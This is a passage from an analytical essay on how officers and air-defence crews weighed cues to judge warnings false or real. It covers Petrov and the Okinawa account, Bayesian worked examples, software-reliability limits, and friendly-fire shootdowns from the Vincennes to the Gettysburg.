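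Bordne has some support. Ota found a second veteran who confirmed the account but would not give his name, and Bordne told The Intercept (*How One Air Force Captain Saved the World From Accidental Nuclear War*, 2015) that two other crew members remembered that morning as clearly as he did. Bruce Blair, in a message that Tovish's article reproduces, called the sequence of events plausible and said he knew of two similar mistakes, one in 1967 and one in the early 1970s, when commands sent out exercise orders as real ones. The code check failed in both cases. On Okinawa, as Bordne tells it, the check passed, so the crew could judge the order only by its circumstances. Blair's examples show that mistaken orders happened, but they are not evidence that one was sent to Okinawa.

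Mindling and the veterans point out that nobody had heard of the incident, and it is hard to see how 32 missiles could come close to launch without starting a rumour. Bordne says that Bassett forbade his men to speak or write home about it, which would explain the lack of talk but not a lack of documents. He also says that an inquest questioned every launch officer and that a court martial tried the major, and either should have left records. The Intercept reported in 2015 that the National Security Archive had requested them. A thorough search that found nothing would be strong evidence against his account, but an unanswered request is not evidence either way. Until such records appear, Okinawa remains a possible but weakly supported example of officers questioning a formally valid order.

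### Quiet lines and dead lines

Savitsky's fear that Moscow had gone silent because of a war was mistaken but plausible. A successful attack destroys sensors, radio stations and the people who operate them, so silence can mean either peace or a successful attack. Hart and Goldwater noted that after the first impacts, the United States would depend on whatever part of its warning and command network survived, mostly aircraft that had taken off in time.

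In the earlier illustration, a radar that would register 95 per cent of attacks stayed silent, and the odds of an attack fell to a twentieth of their previous value. Suppose that a real attacker would have an even chance of destroying the radar before it could report. The probability of silence during an attack then rises from 5 per cent to more than 50, and silence only about halves the odds. It is therefore much weaker evidence against an attack when an officer cannot tell whether the radar is still working.

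He therefore has to distinguish a sensor that reports nothing from a sensor that has stopped reporting. NORAD handled this by constantly sending the other command posts a filler message over the circuits that would carry a real warning. As long as the message kept arriving, they knew that the line was open. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The faulty chip of June 1980 replaced some of these zeros with twos, so the message meant to confirm that the line was open caused the false alarm.

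A routine broadcast can serve the same purpose even if nobody designed it to. If Bordne's account is right, the crews on Okinawa got this kind of evidence from a weather report. Bordne thought it strange that an order to start a nuclear war came at the end of the report, from a man who sounded bored. Headquarters was evidently still standing, and nobody there seemed to be in a hurry. B-59 had no such broadcast from Moscow, and its nearest substitute was the scraps of American radio it picked up before the pursuit.

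The National Security Archive lists loss of contact with political or military leaders among the conditions for activating the Soviet Perimeter system, together with nuclear explosions. A power cut or a broken cable can also cut off a headquarters, so lost contact alone would have been a poor sign of war. Requiring explosions as well made the system much less likely to mistake a fault for an attack, as long as the instruments that detected the explosions were not affected by the same fault as the communication lines.

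## How far to trust a new system, and how the cues combine

A system can give a false warning even when every sensor works and every line is open, if it encounters a situation its designers did not foresee. The newer a system is, the fewer situations it has encountered. Petrov gave Oko's newness as one of his reasons for doubt, and the Thule radar registered the moon as a missile attack within days of entering service.

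A system's age affects how often officers should expect false alarms from it, so it changes the prior odds that an alarm is real before anyone looks at the details. The other cues, such as a small number of missiles or a blank screen, are evidence about one particular alarm.

### What a clean year proves

Suppose a warning system has run for a year without a false alarm, and that false alarms come at random but at a steady average rate. If that rate were three a year, a year with none would still happen about 5 per cent of the time (e⁻³ is about 0.05). At 95 per cent confidence, then, a clean year rules out only rates above about three a year. Under this "rule of three", the upper limit on the rate after a period without events is about three divided by the length of the period. A system would need about 30 clean years to rule out a rate above one false alarm every ten years.

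Oko had a much shorter record. Podvig dates its combat duty from 1982, after launches between March and June had brought the constellation to seven satellites. Forden and colleagues write that the Soviet Union brought the satellites into its strategic command and control only in 1983. Even if the system had raised no false alarms before September 1983, its record covered about fifteen months on the first dating and at most nine on the second. Fifteen months without a false alarm would still be consistent with a rate of 2.4 a year, and nine months with a rate of four.

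The satellites had been flying since 1972, but until 1981 the prototype constellation flew about 30 degrees west of its final position and could not see launches from the American missile bases. Podvig thinks it was probably watching test launches from Vandenberg in California. Hardware failures were also common. Of the first 13 satellites, only seven worked for more than 100 days, and 11 of the first 31 were destroyed by onboard explosives that went off when the satellites lost contact with the ground. These failures were good reason to think the design immature, but they were only indirect evidence about false alarms, since a satellite that has stopped working cannot send one.

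The rule of three also applies only if the risk is the same every day. The alignment that caused Oko's false alarm can occur near the autumn equinox, and the system had been on combat duty for at most one autumn. At the same 95 per cent confidence, one autumn without a false alarm is consistent with a chance of up to 95 per cent that the next autumn will bring one.

Thule had almost no track record. If the station had been on duty for five days without a false alarm, then by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 219 false alarms a year, or one every 40 hours. The radar had also been in service for less than one full cycle of the moon's path across the sky, which takes about a month to repeat.

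These two stations are famous because they failed early, so their failures are not evidence that new systems fail more often than old ones. BMEWS was more than six years old when the solar storm of 1967 seemed to jam it. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 happened at an established headquarters, the first because of simulated data and the second because of a faulty chip. Experience protects best against recurring causes of false alarms, such as moonrise.

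### Failures too rare to test for

Aircraft makers face a more extreme form of the same problem. Regulators commonly ask that a critical flight system have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that nobody could demonstrate such a figure for complex software before putting it into use.

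Their central result is that if an observer starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run without failure for a time *t₀*, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is *t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*). When *t* equals *t₀*, the chance is one half. After one year without failure, the observer should therefore think a failure within the next year as likely as not, and after five days without failure, the same holds for the next five days. The observer would have to see 10,000 years without failure before giving even odds on another 10,000.

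More testing helps less and less, because testers tend to find the frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from a command and control system whose developers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. A thousand such faults would together cause a failure every five years.

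A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without faults can show that it has not. When engineers changed BMEWS to keep lunar echoes out of the computer, they removed a known cause of false alarms but also created a slightly different system with a shorter record.

Littlewood and Strigini considered several ways of justifying more confidence than a test record allows:

- The developers' earlier successes. Starting from no opinion, an observer who has seen a method succeed *n* times out of *n* should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Nine successes out of nine give about 91 per cent. The Soviet Union had built no warning satellites before Oko, and with *n* at zero the formula gives 50 per cent.
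- Mathematical proof. A proof can show that software matches its specification, but the specification is only a description of the world. Oko's designers had chosen a viewing angle at which they expected clouds to return little sunlight, and a proof based on that assumption would have shared the mistake.
- Many copies in service. American telephone switches reportedly kept to three minutes of downtime a year, which the operator could establish because it ran so many of them, though a large outage in January 1990 spoiled the record. A country has one missile warning system, or a few radars of one kind.

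Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that the limits still held. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate enormous amounts of running time, but the main doubt then becomes whether the simulation is right. A simulator could have taken Oko through 10,000 years of American weather without one false alarm if nobody had programmed the simulator to reflect sunlight off high cloud at a shallow angle. The international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability by testing, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

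Commanders can measure the reliability of other parts of a nuclear force by repetition. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes a June 2020 STRATCOM instruction that assigns reliability figures to weapons and to crews' procedures for handling orders. Crews can rehearse a procedure many times, but they cannot rehearse for a cause of false alarms that nobody has thought of.

Podvig reports that the engineers of the Soviet command system wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. They could work towards this target with locks and codes, but they could not have confirmed by testing that they had reached it. An officer who relies on such a target being met is therefore relying on the designers' judgement.

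### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented, and serve only to show how much each cue contributes.

An attack comes once in 100 years on average, and the system would certainly report it. False alarms this strong come three times a year, the highest rate still plausible after a year without one. When the siren sounds, the prior odds of an attack are therefore 0.01 to 3, or 1 to 300.

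The computer then reports five missiles. The probability of seeing so few is 0.05 in a real attack and 0.9 in a false alarm, so the odds of a real attack fall by a factor of 18. The operators see nothing in the satellite picture. The probability of that is 0.3 in a real attack, since a faint trail is easy to miss, and 0.9 in a false alarm, so the odds fall by a further factor of 3. The odds of a real attack are now 1 to 16,200.

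If the officer instead believes a designer who promised one such false alarm in 10,000 years, the officer will consider an attack 100 times more frequent than a false alarm. The same cues then lead to a different conclusion.

| Odds of a real attack | Three false alarms a year | One false alarm in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| When the siren sounds | 1 to 300 | 100 to 1 |
| After five missiles | 1 to 5,400 | about 5.6 to 1 |
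| After the operators see nothing | 1 to 16,200 | about 1.9 to 1 |

In the right-hand column, an attack remains more likely than not, at about 65 per cent, even though both cues point to a false alarm. In this example, the two cues together changed the odds by a factor of 54, whereas the choice between the two false-alarm rates, which reflects how far the system is trusted, changed them by a factor of 30,000.

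Other assumptions change the results but not this pattern. Three false alarms a year is a pessimistic estimate after a year without any, and a rate of one a year gives final odds of 1 to 5,400. If attacks come only once in 1,000 years, even the officer who believes the promise ends with odds of about 1 to 5.

The officer can doubt the alarm without being sure that the designer's promise is wrong. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) point out in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that nobody can be certain of a claim about reliability, including the expert who makes it. Suppose the officer allows one chance in a thousand that the promise is worthless and the true rate is three false alarms a year. The expected rate is then about 0.0031 a year, nearly all of it from that one chance in a thousand. The final odds that the alarm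 is real are about 1 to 17, so an officer who is 99.9 per cent sure of the promise should still expect the alarm to be false.

In *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1995) address this second layer of doubt. They treat a warning as an imperfect signal that updates a degree of belief and can err by missing an attack or raising a false alert. The probabilities are "fuzzy" because there is so little evidence from which to estimate them. They therefore ask how to represent uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, and how much that uncertainty should matter to a prudent decision-maker when a mistake could mean an accidental nuclear attack.

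Officers can also count the same doubt more than once. Petrov said that the system was new, that it was still "raw" and that its alert was suspiciously clean. All three are largely the same doubt about the equipment, so someone who multiplied the odds separately for each would be far too confident that the alarm was false.

### The same alarm in a crisis

A crisis raises the prior odds of an attack. Suppose an attack becomes a hundred times more likely, rising to an expected one a year, or about a 2 per cent chance in any given week. With three false alarms a year, the odds of an attack when the siren sounds are 1 to 3, and the two cues lower them to 1 to 162. An officer who believes the designer's promise starts at 10,000 to 1 in favour of an attack and is still at about 185 to 1 after the same cues. So even in a crisis, an officer who distrusts the system can judge the alarm false from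 the cues, but trusting the system becomes much more dangerous.

The cues may also weaken. A limited strike is more plausible during a confrontation, so the probability that a real attack would involve five missiles might be 0.2. The final odds of a real attack for the distrustful officer are then about 1 to 40. False alarms may also become more frequent if sensors run in unusual modes or an enemy jams them, which would lower those odds.

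Petrov estimated the odds at 50-50. If he expected one attack in 100 years, the two cues in the example would leave him at even odds only if he expected a false alarm like this once in 5,400 years. If he expected one attack a year, he would have to expect such a false alarm once in 54 years. Both false-alarm rates are too low for someone who called the system raw, so unless he thought an attack much more likely than once a year, he probably did not mean 50-50 literally.

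### Two views from one satellite

Multiplying the factors for the missile count and the operators' report assumes that, once we know whether the attack is real, neither affects the chances of the other. That assumption was doubtful at Serpukhov-15. According to Podvig's history of the system, an Oko satellite carried a main telescope with an infrared detector, and several smaller telescopes with a wider view in infrared and visible light that gave the operators an auxiliary picture. The two views came through different optics, but both came from the same spacecraft, in the same position, facing the sun.

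If glare had washed out the operators' picture, they would have seen nothing whether or not missiles were rising. Their report would then have had a likelihood ratio of 1, and the odds would have stayed at 1 to 5,400 for the distrustful officer and 5.6 to 1 for the trusting one.

The shared viewpoint would have mattered more if the operators had seen something. In the example, they see a bright spot with probability 0.7 in a real attack and 0.1 in a false alarm, so a sighting would multiply the odds of an attack by 7. But sunlight strong enough to trigger the computer might well have shown up on their screens too. If it did so half the time, a sighting would multiply the odds by only 1.4. An officer who treated the operators as independent witnesses would have given their agreement far too much weight. Their failure to confirm the launches was still useful evidence against an attack, as long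 as the picture was clear.

### Published models of false warnings

Several researchers have tried to estimate how often false warnings could lead to war. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Navy lieutenant's master's thesis, starts from six Threat Assessment Conferences between 1978 and 1980 and takes the rate of serious false alarms as one a year. The thesis's data show none in the following three years, which, by the rule of three, is just compatible with that rate.

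Under launch on warning, one of two policies Marsh compares, a warning from one type of sensor is enough, so the first opportunity for an accidental war comes after about a year on average. The wait for an actual war would be longer, because the alarm would have to last and the president would have to act on a low-confidence report.

Under a launch-under-attack policy, a second type of sensor must confirm the warning. Marsh allows three minutes for carrying out a launch order, so two false alarms must overlap by at least that long. For a land-based missile with a 30-minute flight, the second alarm must begin within 27 minutes of the first. If alarms arrive independently at one a year, the probability of this is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.000051, and the expected wait for such an overlap is 19,467 years. For submarine missiles, the window is nine minutes and the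 wait about 58,400 years. Marsh regards both figures as cautious because the calculation also counts pairs of alarms from the same type of sensor.

They are not cautious in assuming that the two types of sensor give false alarms independently. If one false alarm in a hundred had a cause that affected both types, such an event would happen about once a century, and the figure of 19,467 years would be irrelevant. One of the six conferences suggests such a cause. Marsh writes that in each case the sensor site saw no sign of a launch, but Hart and Goldwater's list shows that the March 1980 conference followed a Soviet test of real submarine missiles. Satellites and radars can both detect a real rocket while officers misjudge where it is going.

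Waiting for a second sensor to agree also takes time. Marsh estimates that it would report between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch. That leaves a president 13 minutes or more to respond to land-based missiles, but only zero to about three minutes to respond to missiles from a submarine near the coast.

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used NORAD's data to reach the far more alarming conclusion that, under launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about half the time during a lengthy crisis. Much of the difference from Marsh's result comes from what each counted. Marsh had already criticised earlier work by Sennott and Crissey for treating every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm. There were dozens or hundreds of these conferences a year, and in that model war followed if the staff took too long to resolve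 one. Marsh argued that NORAD's staff settled nearly all of them by routine checks. Wallace and colleagues were also describing a crisis, when Marsh's assumption that a calm president would wait for a second sensor is least secure. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, compared four policies, including launch on impact and launch under attack, because the right choice depends partly on how reliable the warning is.

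Bruce Blair's account of how warning crews combined evidence, in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War*, supports the pessimists about crises. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) quote the central passage in the *Appendix and Supplement* to their model. By Blair's account, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and any two of them were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence already counted as one of the two, so one sensor was enough. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable its sensors, and in a crisis it would treat an unexplained outage as a sign of attack.

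Blair's rule is a crude version of the arithmetic in the worked example. It uses intelligence in place of the prior odds, but gives intelligence of any quality the same weight as a radar track. In the crisis example with a distrusted system, the chance of an attack after a satellite alarm alone is one in four, yet the rule would have produced high confidence before anyone had counted the missiles. Under the provision about outages, a solar storm like that of May 1967 could have met the standard without any sensor reporting a missile.

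*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, by Barrett and colleagues, builds these rules into the most detailed public model of false warnings. The model is a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must occur together or in sequence for a false warning to end in a launch. Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries wait for warnings from two types of sensor in calm periods but act on one in a crisis. During a crisis, they also count a suspicious reading left unresolved for too long as a warning. They assume staff take one to six minutes to resolve such a reading, most likely three and a half. In one version leaders may believe a false warning at any time, and in another only during a crisis. The model also covers terrorist nuclear explosions that a government might mistake for an attack by the other side.

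The hardest input to justify is the probability that leaders would launch in response to the most serious kind of false warning. For calm periods Barrett and colleagues had one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, after which Russia did not launch. From it they derived a distribution with an average of one third, which is also the chance of failure that Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives after one success. For crises they had no cases and treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which averages one half. These are honest ways of expressing ignorance, but any total calculated from them is uncertain too. Barrett and colleagues also treated Soviet and Russian procedures as roughly equivalent to American ones, which is hard to reconcile with Podvig's view that Moscow would normally have waited for explosions.

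Later work has widened the question more than it has improved these inputs. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, place false alarms among 14 linked scenarios. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* combines prior, detection and false-alarm probabilities in one test and looks to the death tolls of past wars for the prior. Such data can help estimate how often large wars happen, but not how often a particular satellite reports a cloud as a missile.

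### When distrust hides a real attack

The distrust that protected Petrov from a false alarm would also have slowed his recognition of a real attack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the system with three false alarms a year reports hundreds of missiles. The odds that the attack is real start at 1 to 300. Half of real attacks look like this and only 2 per cent of false alarms do, so the report raises the odds 25-fold. The operators also see trails, which raises the odds another sevenfold, to about 1 to 1.7. The officer should still think a false alarm slightly more likely. If radar then confirms the missiles, with the 95 and 5 per cent reliability used earlier, the odds rise to about 11 to 1. But Soviet radar could not have done that until some 15 minutes after launch, so distrust would have used up half the warning time the satellites were meant to provide. An officer who believed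 the designer's promise would have been convinced within the first few minutes.

Repeated false alarms make this worse. Marsh notes that once decision-makers have judged one alarm false, they will treat a second as further evidence of a fault. Nuño and Standley, writing in War on the Rocks, fear that an enemy could exploit this habit. Marsh, like them, expected people who found an attack unthinkable to hesitate when one came.

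The right level of distrust depends on how much harm waiting could do and how much more it could reveal. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, models an analyst who must either alert a leader now or wait for more signals, some of which may share a source. The analyst has to consider how fast the crisis is moving as well as how likely an attack is.

Soviet planners limited the problem by requiring less of their system. Podvig writes that in practice it had to detect a large attack that could threaten their ability to retaliate, but not isolated launches. By 2002 so many Russian satellites and radars had failed or closed that he thought it highly unlikely that anyone would order a launch based on their data. He argued that the military knew about the decline and must have given the system a smaller role, so the chance of its errors leading to an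 irreversible decision was close to nil. Leaders who trust their warning system this little are unlikely to start a war over a false alarm, but a real warning would also be of little use to them.

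## When people had the cues and still got it wrong

Nobody has yet fired a nuclear weapon because of a false alarm, so the history of nuclear warnings contains no complete failure to examine. Air defence crews also judge from a screen whether an attack is coming, but they fire the weapons themselves, and they have shot down airliners and aircraft from their own side by mistake. In four of these cases, investigators have published enough to show which cues were available and why nobody acted on them.

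### A climbing airliner reported as diving

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai with about 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system, which tracks many aircraft at once, recorded the data on the crew's consoles. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared these recordings with what the crew remembered.

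The airliner climbed steadily inside its 20-mile-wide airway. Its transponder, which answers identification queries by radio, sent a civilian code throughout. Early in the flight, an operator also picked up a code that American intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, which was both a civilian and a military airfield. The operator's equipment queried aircraft within a set band of distance, which he had to move by hand to follow a contact, and he may have left it on the airfield. He announced that the contact was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the identification.

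The F-14 code did not appear again in the roughly four minutes before the captain fired. Missing confirmation of this kind had helped officers in nuclear false alarms. But Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in his review that here it would have meant little, because an attacker can switch to a civilian code or to none, and Iranian fighters had used none in a clash that April.

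A petty officer then began to report that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up, although his own console showed it climbing. The captain's chief adviser on air defence had the same information on his console but passed the reports on without looking at it. He told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that a man already sure he was watching an attack perceived whatever an attack would involve. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, examines a technical explanation, that the computer's track numbers for the airliner and another aircraft had changed places. In that case the petty officer could have been reading a correct altitude for the wrong aircraft.

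Captain Will Rogers could not see the aircraft's altitude himself because the large screens he was using did not show it in real time. He did use one of the officers' cues. He had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles but held back because the aircraft was giving off no radar signals. But the lack of signals could not rule out an attack, because Iran had more than a thousand Maverick missiles, which an aircraft can guide by television without using radar. The aircraft was getting five or six miles closer every minute, and the reports of a dive arrived in the last 20 to 30 seconds before his decision.

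Crowe thought it unlikely that these reports settled the matter, but General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, wrote that the last of them "may have been pivotal". Crowe's doubt is reasonable, because standing directives told crews to treat every aircraft coming out of Iran as "unknown assumed enemy" until something showed otherwise. A civilian code and a flight path within an airway were not enough, since an attacker could use both. The ship's radio warnings went unanswered, but an airline crew not listening to the distress frequency would not have answered either. In the few minutes available, almost nothing except a reply from the pilot could have cleared the aircraft. Crist ordered a correction to the directives afterwards.

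Another American ship, USS Sides, was about 18 miles away and tracked the same aircraft. Its crew identified the aircraft as non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. The evidence was therefore good enough for people outside the gun battle to identify the aircraft correctly, although the officers on the Sides also had less to lose if they were wrong.

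Rogers had asked his regional commander to approve the engagement, and the commander agreed. But the commander's agreement was not independent confirmation, because he had heard from the Vincennes that the contact was an F-14. The same error then reached Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe at first told the public that the aircraft had been diving, outside its normal corridor and faster than 500 miles an hour. The inquiry contradicted him on all three points.

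### One minute in Kuwait

The Vincennes crew misreported correct data from their system. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the crew of an American Patriot battery acted on a false identification by theirs. A Patriot battery is a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. This one was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at it. The crew fired and destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board.

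The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Patriot classified missiles partly by their flight path, and its designers had written the criteria to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. A Tornado beginning its descent met those criteria. The inquiry board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Narrowing them would have been a plausibility check, but someone had to do it before the war because the Patriot crew had only about a minute to decide.

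Patriot also queried the aircraft's transponder and got no answer. A missile would not have answered, but neither would an aircraft with a failed transponder. The Tornado's had probably failed because of a power fault that the cockpit did not show. The battery could have asked for a second, simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it.

Suppose that 1,000 friendly aircraft fly past a battery for every anti-radiation missile fired at it, and that one aircraft in 100 has a dead transponder. That gives ten silent aircraft for each missile. If the criteria for a missile are so broad that one in five of these silent aircraft fits them at some point, the battery will class two friendly aircraft as missiles for every real one, and a crew that trusts the symbol will be wrong two times in three. If only one in 50 fits, there will be one misclassified aircraft for every five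 real missiles. The crew cannot tell which case applies, because the symbol on the screen looks the same in both.

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The board believed that Patriot would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But training taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it covered general types of threat rather than how to spot a false alarm. Waiting is also dangerous, because a real anti-radiation missile could kill the crew before they identified it.

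The crew also had no quick way to check with anyone. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air traffic. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if it had seen this traffic.

### No reply from command

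Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 took off from Tehran on 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired missiles into Iraq and while Iranian air defences were expecting an American response. A missile unit shot the airliner down, killing all 176 people aboard. FlightGlobal puts the start of the take-off run at 06:11 and the first missile shortly before 06:15.

Binnie (2020), citing Iran's first account in the defence publication Janes, reported that the unit's radar was out of alignment by 107 degrees, which made the airliner seem to be coming from a completely different direction. According to WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020), the operator reported the contact to his command as a threat. He got no reply and fired, although the rules forbade individual units to do so without an order.

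The operator had a good rule and followed the first half of it. But when he got no answer, he thought the decision was his, although under the rule the lack of an answer was a reason not to fire. Savitsky, the captain of B-59, had made a similar mistake when he read Moscow's silence as a sign of war.

The centre that coordinates civil and military flights had better evidence, including the flight plan and civilian radar data, but *Command and Control Failures*, a chapter of a Canadian government report, notes that Iran has not shown whether anyone passed it to the missile unit. The error might also have been noticed earlier, because nine other flights had left the airport that day and every one that the unit tracked should have appeared in the wrong place. The Canadian report, *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, argues that command should have noticed, since Iran's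 stated procedures suggest that the unit had very likely consulted it about some of those flights. However, according to FlightGlobal's timings, the unit changed its operating mode only about four minutes before the airliner's take-off run, and it may not have been tracking everything before then.

### Equipment that failed quietly

In the best-documented recent case, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 jets in the Red Sea on the night of 21 December 2024. The jets were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman, but the cruiser's crew mistook them for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking the carrier's group. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

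Two systems should have shown that the jets were friendly: the ship's identification equipment, which queries transponders, and Link 16, a radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Both had been failing for weeks. Investigators quoted in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) blamed "expectation and false belief" that they were working. The sailors on watch did not know that the identification system was faulty, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A missing friendly signal therefore looked to them like evidence of an enemy, even though missing signals were normal for their equipment that month.

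Observers on the Gettysburg also believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed, which seemed to rule out the obvious innocent explanation. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier group and had not taken part in planning that day's strikes. The investigators still found "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets (The Washington Times, 2025), and judged the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, 2025).

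Some people doubted the identification, but sailors ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists among the causes a "lack of forceful backup", the Navy's phrase for subordinates failing to press a concern on a superior. On the carrier, the officer overseeing the battle gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. The Gettysburg had fired both missiles within about a minute, so only an immediate order could have saved the first jet, but the ship was also targeting a third jet.

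Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, by the retired cruiser captain Kevin Eyer, gives more detail, but it is less certain because Eyer wrote before the Navy published its findings and relied on unnamed sources. In his account, one operator had received a valid friendly reply from the jet. The ship then switched off much of its radar to land a helicopter, and when the jet reappeared, somebody labelled it a missile. Another operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer. Somebody on the carrier announced over the radio that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough.

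Eyer also describes an automatic safeguard. Before every shot, the ship's system queries the target and will not fire if it gives the right coded reply. But the safeguard depended on the identification system that was failing, so it could not catch that system's errors.

Mistakes of this general kind continue. CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, attributed the loss of three jets in March 2026 to Kuwaiti fire in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). In December, an American aircraft shot down an F-16 through what the military called "incorrect targeting", according to *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026).

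### Trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) use American air-defence incidents as one of three case studies, alongside Tesla's Autopilot and incidents involving Boeing and Airbus aircraft. They warn that the bias can cause even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

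People can rely too much on a machine in two ways. They may never look at the contrary evidence, or they may look at it and defer to the machine anyway. The Gettysburg's crew mostly failed in the first way. Petrov risked the second when his computer and his operators disagreed. On the Vincennes, the adviser instead deferred to colleagues and ignored a machine that was right. Keeping a person in the chain guards against some machine errors, but that person can also misread or ignore correct data.

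Few experiments have tested the bias in military settings. In one of the largest, researchers registered their predictions in advance and then gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants' trust in the machine clearly depended on their background knowledge of AI. Those who knew least were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the best informed.

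This pattern partly fits the cases. The Patriot crew was fully trained to operate its system but had little training in how it could fail, whereas Petrov worked on Oko's software every day. But the participants came from the general public, faced no danger, and reported a general familiarity with AI, which is different from knowing the faults of a particular radar. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a little familiarity with AI increases trust in it than that experts remain sceptical when in danger.

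Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, think that badly designed automation could make nuclear warning systems harder for their users to understand, and that people might surrender their judgement to it in a crisis. They also expect that well-designed automation could process information faster and give leaders more time. They think countries that doubt they could retaliate after an attack will be the most willing to accept risky automation. Officers in those countries also have the least time to question it.

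### What the officers had that the crews lacked

Each cue that helped officers reject false nuclear warnings depends on something in the officer's situation. The officer needs some minutes to see whether an expected sign of attack appears. Comparing sensors requires a second channel, or at least sight of the raw data. Discounting a system sensibly requires knowing how it fails. A doubt is useful only if the officer is allowed to report it and somebody receives the report. An officer who is unsure can risk calling an alarm false only if nothing irreversible follows at once. The table compares Petrov's position with those of the four crews.

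| Condition | Petrov, 1983 | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 | Tehran, 2020 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | No set limit; he took a few minutes | Under 5 minutes | About 1 minute | Under 4 minutes from take-off | Two shots within about a minute |
| Raw data or second channel | Operators watching the satellite picture | On the consoles, but key men did not look | No view of wider air traffic | Civilian data held elsewhere | Both main channels unreliable |
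| Knowledge of how the system fails | Worked on its software | Stray code not recognised | No emphasis on false alarms | Misalignment not noticed | Watch unaware of the fault |
| Somebody to hear a doubt | Direct line to the next command post | One doubt, which nobody took up | Radio relay only | No reply | Warnings unheard or ignored |
| No irreversible step | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The second and fourth rows show that meeting a condition on paper is not enough. The Vincennes had excellent raw data, but nobody had the attention to look at it, and the Gettysburg had people who knew the truth but could not make themselves heard.

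The last row shows the sharpest difference between Petrov and the crews, and a short calculation shows why it matters so much. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *F* the harm of acting on a false alarm and *M* the harm of ignoring a real attack. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *F* from acting and *p* × *M* from not acting, so acting is better only when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*).

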